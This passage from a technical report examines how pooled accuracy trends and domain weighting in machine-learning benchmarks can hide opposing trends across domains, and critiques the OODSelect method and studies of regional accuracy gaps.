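Model 2 predicts "cat" more often than Model 1. Its accuracy is 7 points higher indoors and 12 points lower outdoors, which can happen even if neither model uses the background.

*Accuracy on the Curve* includes a theorem about this effect. It assumes that, within each class, the images look the same in both domains. The gap between a model's accuracies in the two domains is then

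(share of class 1 × share of class 2) / (share of domain 1 × share of domain 2) × link × |accuracy on class 1 − accuracy on class 2|

where "link" is the difference between the shares of the two classes that lie in domain 1. In the example, the first factor is 1 and the link is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Model 2 has a gap of 25 points between cats and dogs, so its gap between indoors and outdoors is 19 points.

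The researchers suggest that models which differ mainly in how readily they choose one class could trace out a curve in this way, though they call the setting simplified. The assumption also removes the background, so it leaves out what people usually mean by a spurious background. A falling trend in a domain with a lopsided class mix therefore doesn't show that models rely on the background. Comparing accuracies for each class within each domain would help separate the two explanations.

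### How a shared domain lifts the trend

In these experiments, the ID and OOD sets both include the majority domain, so it affects both axes of the plot. The next table shows how this affects four invented models that lie on a curve like the ones above. The last row adds a second OOD test set, with 10% majority and 90% minority images.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
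| Majority accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Minority accuracy | 60% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| ID accuracy (90/10) | 69.0% | 77.5% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| OOD accuracy (50/50) | 65.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| OOD accuracy (10/90) | 61.0% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 77.0% |

From Model 1 to Model 2, majority accuracy rises by 10 points and minority accuracy falls by 5. ID accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points. On the 50/50 test, OOD accuracy rises by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, so the slope is 2.5 / 8.5 = 0.29. On the 10/90 test, OOD accuracy changes by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points, so the slope is −3.5 / 8.5 = −0.41. The trend changes sign even though only the test set's proportions differ.

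The pattern is also harder to see in the 50/50 row than in the minority row. Minority accuracy falls and then recovers, while 50/50 accuracy rises throughout and speeds up towards the end. This agrees with the real data, where the curve was much easier to see after the researchers separated the two domains.

For other proportions, write p for the majority's share of the ID set, q for its share of the OOD set, and k for the change in minority accuracy per point of majority accuracy. Then

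slope = (q + (1 − q)k) / (p + (1 − p)k)

If all models have the same minority accuracy, k is zero and the slope is q/p. In the 50/50 design, this is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. This upward trend comes entirely from the majority images that both test sets contain.

A slope of zero is therefore the wrong dividing line between helpful and harmful trends in such a plot. Solving the equations for ID and OOD accuracy gives

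m = 2.25 × OOD accuracy − 1.25 × ID accuracy

If the pooled OOD trend has slope b, minority accuracy changes by 2.25b − 1.25 points for each point of ID accuracy, so it falls when b is below about 0.56. A slope of 0.4 looks healthy, but minority accuracy then falls by 0.35 points for each ID point. The pooled trend itself falls only when the minority loses more than one point for every point the majority gains.

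The same happens when results are scattered. Suppose majority and minority accuracies vary equally across models but are uncorrelated. The 90/10 and 50/50 accuracies still have a correlation of 0.78, because both are computed from the same two accuracies. Even if majority and minority accuracies were perfectly negatively correlated, the 50/50 trend would be flat, so no relation between the two domains can make it fall when their accuracies vary equally.

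The accuracy figures are correct, and someone whose photos split evenly between the domains would get more correct answers from Model 2 than from Model 1. But the rise in aggregate accuracy is weak evidence that a gain on familiar data carries over to unfamiliar data, because half of the OOD images are of the familiar kind.

The OOD sets of iWildCam-WILDS and Camelyon17-WILDS lack this overlap because they contain only images from new cameras and a new hospital, respectively. FMoW-WILDS has partial overlap, since the same world regions appear in training and in the OOD set.

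The curve also causes problems for a method that predicts OOD accuracy without labels. Earlier work found that agreement, the rate at which two models give the same answer, often follows the same line as accuracy. Researchers can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled data and use its line to estimate the accuracy line. *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that agreement lay above accuracy on the three data sets where the domain predicts the label, so the method would overestimate OOD accuracy there. A plausible reason is that models relying on the same background make the same mistakes, and agreement counts shared mistakes the same as shared correct answers.

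### Rankings depend on the weights too

A comparison of two models is an accuracy trend with only two points, so it depends on the weights in the same way. Of the two models at hospitals A and B, the second is 5 points better at A and 10 points worse at B. It led 86% to 84% overall when B supplied 20% of the X-rays, but it would trail 77% to 78% if B supplied 40%. The models tie when B's share is 5 / (5 + 10), or one-third, which is the sign-change weight for two models.

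With more domains, if one model is ahead in some and behind in others, some choice of domain weights will reverse the models' order in overall accuracy, though the weights may have to be extreme.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested how stable model rankings are on four language-model benchmarks. It drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the individual questions and recomputed the scores of 8 to 14 models, mostly from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2. On ANLI, a set of 1,200 problems about whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. A model's score moved by up to 10% on ANLI and two other benchmarks, but by only up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles, where fewer than 0.01% of the draws reversed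 a ranking.

These results mostly show how close the scores were, since randomly weighting individual questions hardly changes the domain shares. If a quarter of 1,200 questions came from one subject, that subject's share would stay between about 19% and 31% in nearly all of the 100,000 draws. Statisticians use this kind of weighting, called the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate sampling error. For a model with 60% accuracy on 1,200 questions, it moves the score by about 1.4 points in a typical draw, as much as choosing 1,200 new questions would. If two models swap ranks in half of the draws, they are effectively tied.

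Ailem and colleagues also based weights on a benchmark's structure, grouping questions by which models answered them correctly. One scheme kept a single typical question from each group, so large groups lost their extra influence. Across this and related schemes, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. The single-question scheme changes the proportions far more than random weights do, but its scores depend on very few questions.

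### Measuring how evenly accuracy is spread

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a number between 0 and 1, called HARMONY, to indicate whether a benchmark's overall score represents its parts. An algorithm first divides the questions into groups on which the model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. Each group i has a share wᵢ of the questions and an accuracy aᵢ, and μ is the model's overall accuracy. The group receives a mass

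pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

scaled so that the masses add up to 1. Groups whose accuracy is far from the overall score get little mass. The constant b sets what counts as far. HARMONY is the entropy of the masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value. It equals 1 when all groups have the same mass.

One study computed HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It then removed questions that were very similar to others, cutting 5% to 50% of each benchmark, with the largest cuts where HARMONY was lowest. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with high HARMONY. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with low HARMONY, accuracy shifted substantially, and many shifts were statistically significant. Part of this difference may come from the size of the cut, because benchmarks with low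 HARMONY also lost more questions. A change in proportions that moves all models' scores equally does not change their ranking.

HARMONY doesn't directly measure how much the weights matter. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of three groups that hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions. No reweighting can change its score, but its HARMONY is only 0.82 because the groups differ in size. Now suppose the three groups are equal in size and the model scores 40%, 70% and 100%. Reweighting could move its score almost anywhere between 40% and 100%, yet its HARMONY is 0.98. This is because Uzunoğlu and colleagues set b in proportion to the typical spread of the group accuracies, with a minimum of 2 points, so larger gaps come with a larger tolerance. They describe HARMONY as a complement to results for each group, which would show the difference between these two cases.

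### Leaving a domain out

Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of choosing training data for language models that learn by solving problems with checkable answers. For one analysis, the researchers scored nine versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which differ in the method used, on five mathematics, four logic and three science benchmarks, and combined the scores in several ways.

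| Summary | Mathematics | Logic | Science | Rank correlation with first row | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 3.31 points |
| Each of the 12 benchmarks counts equally | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.88 | 2.79 points |
| Six benchmarks, five of them mathematics | 83% | 0% | 17% | −0.33 | 0.90 points |

The method that led on the six benchmarks did not lead when all three domains counted equally. One of the nine methods had the highest logic score and the lowest science score, so a summary that leaves out logic hides its main strength.

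With all 12 benchmarks included, reweighting changed little. Weighting them by their number of questions also gave a correlation of 0.88, and removing one benchmark at a time gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.98. Liang and colleagues conclude that the missing logic domain drives the disagreement more than the weighting of the rest. However, their alternatives did little to test large changes in weight. Counting each benchmark equally, for example, leaves logic at exactly a third. The six-benchmark summary also drops two of the three science benchmarks and raises the share of mathematics to 83%, so the change isn't due to logic alone.

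Some of the reordering is probably noise. With nine methods, a rank correlation has to be around 0.7 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so −0.33 suggests the rankings are unrelated rather than opposite. Each score averages only three training runs, and all nine methods are within 0.90 points of each other on the six benchmarks. In the same study's main experiment, which used a different starting model and 12 runs per method, none of the eight methods that select or reweight training answers clearly beat the standard one. The leading selection method in that experiment also changed when the number of runs rose from three to 12.

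### A change of places without a change of leader

*Dual Exam* shows in detail which models change rank when the domains are weighted differently. Its overall score for AI agents, which choose actions step by step, weights 10 models' results by the number of items in each domain. The paper also reports a version in which the four domains count equally. The table shows four of the models, with domain scores calculated from the published scores for each task category.

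| | Physical | Digital | Social | Scientific | Weighted by items | Equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 48% | 23% | 18% | 10% | | |
| GPT 6 Astra | 34.6 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 50.6 | 31.3 (1st) | 32.5 (1st) |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 23.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 20.7 (2nd) | 22.7 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.2 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 20.1 (3rd) | 20.8 (5th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.9 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 18.3 (6th) | 23.2 (2nd) |

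Weighting the domains equally cuts the share of physical tasks from 48% to 25%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is weak on these tasks, so it rises from sixth place to second. Its new lead over GPT 5.6 Sol is only 0.4 points, and it would be behind without its advantage in one category of social tasks, the management of water, soil and climate resources. DeepSeek scores 43.9 in this category and GPT 5.6 Sol scores 10.9. The category has 56 items built from 11 templates, and under equal domain weights it shifts the gap by 2.3 points in DeepSeek's favor. The paper doesn't claim that the changes in rank are statistically significant.

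GPT 6 Astra stays first because it leads by wide margins in three of the four domains, and other models beat it only on the social tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash would overtake it only if the social tasks made up more than about 70% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other three domains.

The second half of *Dual Exam* tests world models, systems that generate images or video of what would happen after a given action. Its eight scenarios count equally, at 12.5% each, and GPT-Image-2 leads MiniMax H3 overall by 21.7 to 17.3. But on scenes of robots and other physical manipulation, MiniMax H3 leads by 53.8 to 20.9. MiniMax H3 would lead overall if that scenario had more than about 22.9% of the weight, less than twice its current share, and the other seven split the rest equally. Someone choosing a world model to train robots could therefore reasonably prefer MiniMax H3 despite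 the published ranking.

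## Do real benchmarks hide opposite trends?

Widely used benchmarks contain large sets of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, even though those models tend to do better on the whole test set. The main evidence comes from Salaudeen and colleagues, who searched seven shifted test sets for such examples with an algorithm called OODSelect. But the algorithm picks examples based on which models got them right, so the sets it finds may not match any domain a user would meet. In studies that fixed domains such as hospitals, camera sites or world regions in advance, accuracy in every domain has mostly risen with ID accuracy, though often at unequal rates.

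### How OODSelect works

The algorithm starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. Here is a small version with three models and eight photos.

| | ID accuracy | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | All eight | E to H only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
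| Model 2 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 50% |

A selection vector has a 1 for each example to keep and a 0 for each to drop. The vector that keeps photos E to H is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). A model's accuracy on the selection is the fraction of kept examples it gets right. Across the three models, accuracy on photos E to H falls from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on all eight photos rises from 50% to 75%.

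For a chosen size S, OODSelect looks for the selection that gives the lowest correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. Trying every selection is impossible, since there are more than 10^1,000 ways to pick 1,000 photos out of 6,122. Instead, the algorithm lets each entry of the vector take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the entries in small steps to reduce

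correlation + λ × (S − sum of the entries)²

The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes keeping too many or too few examples. The entries should end up close to 0 or 1. A search like this can miss the best selection. On one set of tumour patches, the correlation was −0.91 for 1,000 patches, +0.07 for 2,500 and −0.99 for 5,000, so the search almost certainly failed at the middle size.

For each data set, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different architectures, pretraining and settings. They used 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to choose the best version of the search. They measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%, which had no influence on which examples the algorithm picked.

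### What it found

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested OOD on a fifth, from a single institution. Terra Incognita uses animal photos from three camera sites for training and one for testing. In PACS, the OOD images are sketches. VLCS combines four photo collections, one of which is the OOD set.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as accuracy on the inverse line, and treat anything between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The next table shows the largest selection from each test set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The correlations come from their detailed results, and each percentage is the selection's share of the test set.

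| OOD test set | Models | Examples | Correlation, full set | Largest falling subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
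| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The falling subset of CivilComments may be larger than the table shows, because Salaudeen and colleagues tested no size between 25,000 comments, where the correlation is −0.96, and 50,000, where it is +0.98.

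Salaudeen and colleagues report some inconsistent numbers for the chest X-rays. The subset's share is 75% in their summary table and 77% in a figure caption. The correlation is −0.60 in the same figure but −0.46 in the detailed results, where the stated error of 0.14 puts −0.60 at the edge of the range.

For Terra Incognita, the paper highlights a subset of 1,000 photos (16%) with a correlation of −0.77, lists a subset of 1,500 photos (25%) in the summary table, and describes a 30% subset in the main text as having a notable negative correlation. But in the detailed results, the correlation is −0.26 at 29% and −0.12 at 33%, which is weak by the paper's own standard.

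The text and the detailed results differ more for PACS. In the text, the correlation is −0.33 with 8% of the sketches and 0.01 with 60%. In the detailed results, it is 0.01 with 19% and about 0.5 with 60%. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a subset as small as the one in PACS may not be informative.

### Checks on the result

Salaudeen and colleagues compared their selections with random ones of the same size and with the examples the models got wrong most often. Here are the correlations for the chest X-rays.

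| X-rays kept | Share | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 65,000 | 91% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 70,000 | 98% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Random subsets behave like the full set, so a smaller test set doesn't by itself produce a falling trend. Difficulty alone can produce a moderate one in some test sets, though never one close to the −0.99 that OODSelect finds. The correlation is between −0.30 and −0.44 for the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest patches from hospital 5, which are falling trends by the paper's standard. For the 1,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong, the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because no model got any of them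 right.

Chance can't explain the correlation, because it was measured on models that were not used to select the examples. If each model's answers were random, a search over thousands of examples would still find some that the better models happened to get wrong, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It would then vanish on new models. A correlation of −0.99 on new models means that better models share a tendency to fail on these examples. Some of this agreement could come from closely related models, such as 50-layer and 152-layer versions of the same network, appearing in both groups, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole families of architectures kept apart. The strength of the correlations changed, but they report the same conclusions and show the chest X-rays, their strongest case, as an example.

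Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using it doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for the chest X-rays, CivilComments, VLCS and Terra Incognita, and roughly true for hospital 4. But on the subsets from hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive. Models with higher ID accuracy still tend to rank higher out of distribution there, so the negative ordinary correlation must come from a minority of models far from the rest.

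OODSelect chose each subset separately, and subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random selections did. This shows that the search is fairly stable, but not that the selected examples have anything visible in common, because every search used the same table of answers and would tend to pick the same examples.

### Every example has a slope

The averaging rule for slopes works for domains of any size, even a single example. In the table of eight photos, photos A to D each have a fitted slope of 5, E and F have a slope of 0, and G and H have a slope of −5. Slopes this large are normal for single photos, because accuracy on one photo jumps between 0 and 1 while ID accuracy changes by only 20 points. The pooled slope is the average of the eight, 1.25.

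To get a falling subset, we can sort the photos by slope and keep the lowest ones. The four lowest slopes average −2.5. Adding a rising photo brings the average to −1, and adding another brings it to zero. A falling subset can therefore contain up to five of the eight photos, even though only two have a falling trend.

The same is true of any test set on plain axes. If at least one example has a negative slope, a falling subset exists, and its largest possible size depends on how many examples are flat or falling and how steep the others are. The search can fail only if no example has a negative slope, as in the skill-and-difficulty model. Kaplun and colleagues had already found falling images in ordinary benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that OODSelect finds some. The new results show how large the subsets are, using a large number of models.

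A large set of examples with a negative correlation can also contain only a few on which better models do worse. Suppose we add photos G and H to 96 photos that all three models get right. The models' accuracies on these 98 photos are 100%, 99.0% and 98.0%, so the correlation is −1, even though better models do worse on only two photos and the slope is −0.1. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations without slopes, so the 55,000 X-rays could contain many examples on which better models fail or a much smaller number mixed with easy ones.

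In the subset of 60,000 X-rays, the correlation is about zero, so these X-rays contribute almost nothing to the pooled slope. By the remainder formula, the other 11,433, which are 16% of the test set, must have a slope about six times the pooled one. Accuracy on them can rise by at most 100 points, so the pooled trend can rise by at most about 16 points from the worst model to the best. The rising line therefore depends on an even smaller share of the X-rays than the earlier calculation for 55,000 suggested. These figures are approximate because the correlations are on the probit scale.

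### Falling subsets without a falling domain

Now suppose that photos A, C, E and G come from one hospital and B, D, F and H from another. The three models score 50%, 75% and 75% at the first hospital and 50%, 50% and 75% at the second. The fitted slope is 1.25 at both. Photos E to H, on which accuracy falls steeply, are split evenly between the hospitals. Neither hospital would be better off with Model 1, even though it is the best model on half of the photos.

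Six of the seven OOD sets each come from a single hospital, institution, camera site, image style or photo collection. CivilComments is the possible exception. In the other six, OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy across models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. OODSelect is therefore separating examples within a single source, such as one hospital, rather than separating one source from another. These examples could differ in many ways, only some of which correspond to recognisable groups.

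The selections do limit how low the correlation in a named group could be. If the search works well, the lowest correlation it finds for 55,000 X-rays is close to the lowest that any group of that size could have. On PACS, the search found no falling trend on a fifth or more of the sketches, so a named group of that size, such as all the sketches with thick lines, is unlikely to have one among these models. On the chest X-rays, a named group that includes 70% of the patients could have a falling trend, but the selection can't show whether such a group exists.

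### What the selected examples have in common

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the subsets are meaningful groups. Their clearest support comes from the chest X-rays, which include patient information. The selected X-rays differ significantly from the full OOD set in sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, the presence of support devices, and a category of lung-lining conditions called "Pleural Other". The share of X-rays without a finding is nearly the same (39% against 38%), so a change in class balance doesn't explain the fall.

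The largest difference they highlight is in Pleural Other, which has a share of 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set. These percentages are hard to interpret because, if 39% of the selected X-rays have no finding, at most 61% can have a pleural condition, assuming such conditions count as findings. The 68% must therefore be calculated from a different set of X-rays, perhaps only those for which this label exists.

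A difference in a patient group's share is also weaker evidence than a trend in accuracy within that group. In their introduction, Salaudeen and colleagues write that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). Their evidence is that the subset contains more patients with pleural conditions. With tens of thousands of X-rays, even small differences in a group's share are statistically significant, and accuracy within that group could still rise with overall accuracy. A direct test would plot accuracy on all such patients, including those the algorithm left out.

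In Terra Incognita, the examples that OODSelect kept include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photos, while the ones it dropped include centered bobcats in daylight. This fits the idea that models use daylight as a shortcut. A biologist could name infrared photos as a group in advance, and a trend line for all of them would test this idea.

For data sets without such information, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI systems to describe how the selected images differ from the training images. For PACS, where all the OOD images are sketches, the systems suggested extreme wide-angle shots, extreme close-ups and extreme weather. For VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues call the method inconsistent and suggest it as a direction for future work. They also tried selecting the images least similar to the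 training data according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This usually gave positive correlations, so the images that produce falling trends aren't just the most unusual-looking ones.

They respond to the lack of clear descriptions by arguing that models may rely on features people can't see. For example, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody yet knows how. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a subset just because nobody can describe it. But a hospital can't act on a warning about a group of patients if it can't tell which patients are in the group.

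Wrong labels are another possible cause. Suppose an X-ray shows a disease but is labelled "no finding". If 60% of weak models and 90% of strong ones detect the disease, recorded accuracy on this X-ray falls from 40% to 10%. Kaplun and colleagues point out that wrongly labelled examples naturally have falling trends. They filtered such images out, but OODSelect has no such filter. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method doesn't confuse spurious features with label noise, because correlations are weak on the examples that models misclassify most often. That check mostly catches wrong labels on easy examples, which have flat trends because nearly every model is marked wrong on them. It is less likely to catch a wrongly labelled X-ray of medium difficulty.

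Some images also have more than one reasonable label. Kaplun and colleagues show a photo of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball, labelled "Dalmatian". Only the more accurate models detect the ball, which makes them less likely to predict the correct label. Kaplun and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the falling trends they found to wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Models trained on other data

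Salaudeen and colleagues also tested zero-shot vision-language models on the selected examples. These models learn from images paired with text and had no further training on the task. Their accuracy on the selected examples rose with ID accuracy in every data set. The lowest correlation in each was 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

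One reading is that these examples hurt better models only when those models learned the task from this particular training data. Photos of bobcats at night are a problem for a model that learned about bobcats from daytime photos at three camera sites, but not for one that learned from a wide range of images. Kaplun and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-10, where pretraining left almost no images with falling trends.

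Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust to spurious features. If a model wasn't trained on either data set, both the ID and the selected examples are OOD for it, so the plot no longer compares familiar with unfamiliar data. The models may also have seen the images during training, because many of these data sets are public. In both cases there is no reason to expect the ID–OOD contrast that made accuracy on the selected examples fall for other models. Still, the subsets give someone choosing among vision-language models no evidence of a falling trend.

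### "Often" or "can be"

In the abstract of their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues give as their main finding that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different OOD examples. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that it "can be an artifact".

The evidence supports the softer wording. "Often" is a claim about frequency across benchmarks, but the study covers six data sets, and the size of the falling subset ranges from 6% to 77%. Both versions of the abstract also mention subsets with over half of the standard OOD set, but in the detailed results only the chest X-rays have one that large. "Artifact" is also a strong word, because the pooled line correctly describes how total accuracy changes across these models, and it would still do so if we knew which subset each example belonged to.

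Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in the aggregate. They answer that a biased association, such as the one between occupation and gender, may be so common that it appears in both the training data and the OOD data. Models that use it then score well on the benchmark but harm the people the association doesn't fit. This argument is sound and doesn't depend on OODSelect, but it does require identifying those people, which again calls for groups defined by something other than the models' mistakes.

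### Groups defined before looking at the results

In two studies, researchers plotted the trend for a group they had chosen in advance, and it agreed with the overall trend. Kaplun and colleagues took only the dog classes from the rebuilt ImageNet test set and found that accuracy on dogs closely followed overall ImageNet accuracy. Miller and colleagues found the same for the worst-performing region in satellite images, as described earlier.

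Test images can also be grouped without using their labels. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predicted probabilities for each test image. If the average spreads over many classes, the image gets a high "confusion score". Because the score doesn't depend on the correct answer, anyone can compute it for a new image to find its group.

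The networks' accuracy was 83% on the original CIFAR-10 test images and 57% on CINIC-10, while the average confusion score was 0.36 on the first set and 0.64 on the second. The different proportions of easy and confusing images explain much of this gap in accuracy. The OOD sets contained more high-confusion images, and most of the drop in accuracy came from them. By grouping images by their score, Şimşek and colleagues could predict the OOD accuracy of a range of models using only the labels of the ID test set.

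Networks can also agree on the wrong answer for low-confusion images. For example, they link a sea background with ships, so they misclassify planes photographed over the sea. Şimşek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger networks did worse than smaller ones on minority groups because they memorised training examples. This is a falling trend in groups defined in advance, but across network sizes rather than a broad collection of models.

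### Photos from different parts of the world

World regions are a good test because people defined them long before anyone trained a classifier. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 98 image models on two collections of household photos, Dollar Street and GeoDE. Dollar Street has about 38,000 images from 54 countries in four regions. GeoDE has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, roughly balanced across Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia, according to *GeoDE* (2023), which introduced it.

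For each test set, Richards and colleagues fitted a line to the models' accuracies, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis.

| Test set | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test images) | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (art and other depictions) | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |

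For each point gained on ImageNet, accuracy rose less than half as much on Dollar Street as on any of the other sets. Within Dollar Street, it rose almost twice as fast for European photos as for African ones. The paper doesn't report the two slopes. If they averaged 0.53 and differed by a factor of two, they would be about 0.71 and 0.35, and a model 20 points better on ImageNet would be about 14 points better on European photos and 7 points better on African ones.

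Accuracy rose in both regions, so this isn't masking as defined in this report. On average, models that did better on ImageNet also did better on African photos. But the pooled slope overstates how much accuracy improved on those photos, and the gap between the regions grew as the models improved.

Richards and colleagues report that the gap on Dollar Street more than tripled between their weakest and best models. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a model that does badly everywhere can't have a large gap. The increase is smaller when measured from a stronger baseline. ResNets, a standard family of networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

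On GeoDE, the regions improved at much more similar rates, and higher ImageNet accuracy didn't predict a smaller gap. The gap averaged 5.0 points for the ResNets and was 6.5 points for the best CLIP model. The same two continents can therefore have very different slopes in one photo collection and similar slopes in another.

The scoring may explain some of the difference. Most models could only answer with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Richards and colleagues matched each Dollar Street category to one of them. For example, "doing dishes" became "dishwasher", "washing clothes" became "washing machine" and "home" became "manufactured home". A model that correctly recognizes a person washing plates in a bowl would get no credit. If poorer households have more such photos, the matching lowers African accuracy and limits how much it can rise. CLIP models didn't need the matching and used Dollar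 Street's own categories, so the plot combines two ways of scoring.

One experiment suggests that much of the gap arises in this last step from features to answers. Richards and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network on Dollar Street's training images. Its accuracy on separate Dollar Street photos rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, which the network hadn't trained on, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. So the network's internal features already distinguished many of the objects. The more varied training photos probably helped too, since matching categories can't easily explain the whole improvement on GeoDE.

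*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Generalization on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024) is the later, published version of the study. Its narrower title fits the evidence better than "real-world generalization", because the results differ even between two crowdsourced collections.

One likely reason for unequal slopes is where the training images come from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites several studies which found that ImageNet and other open image collections over-represent North America and Europe. Models that get better at recognising the objects in these collections would improve most on photos from similar homes.

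Newer models still show regional gaps. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) tested large vision-language models on GeoDE and found the highest accuracy on European photos. Other regions outside Africa were up to 3 points behind Europe, and African photos were 2 to 4 points below the overall average. These gaps are small, but the available figures give each region's accuracy and not its slope across many models, so we can't tell from them whether progress is widening or closing the gaps.

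The gaps can be much larger on other tasks. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) asked four vision-language models to guess where street photos were taken. On average, the models named the correct city for 56.5% of photos from a mainly Western group of countries and 37.4% of photos from African countries. The gap was 9.7 points for Google's Gemini and 26.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yet the two models had nearly the same overall accuracy, 64.3% and 63.3%, on the sample of photos used to compare the models with people.

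## When is the pooled line the right summary, and how can it be checked?

The pooled line is the right summary when the goal is to choose a single model for a population with the same mixture of domains as the test set, and all errors matter equally. In that case, it correctly shows whether expected accuracy rises with ID accuracy. Other decisions need separate domain lines or different weights. Researchers can check whether these change the conclusion by fitting a line for each domain and recomputing the pooled slope for the mixture they expect in use.

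### Decisions that fit the pooled line

Suppose a wildlife agency wants to install one classifier on all its cameras. It expects photos from the meadow, the riverbank and the forest in the same 60:30:10 ratio as in the earlier example, and each mistake takes up a few minutes of someone's time. The relevant figure is then the pooled slope of 0.81. At that slope, the 90% model gets 162 more photos right per 1,000 than the 70% model, so the agency should choose it even though it does worse in the forest.

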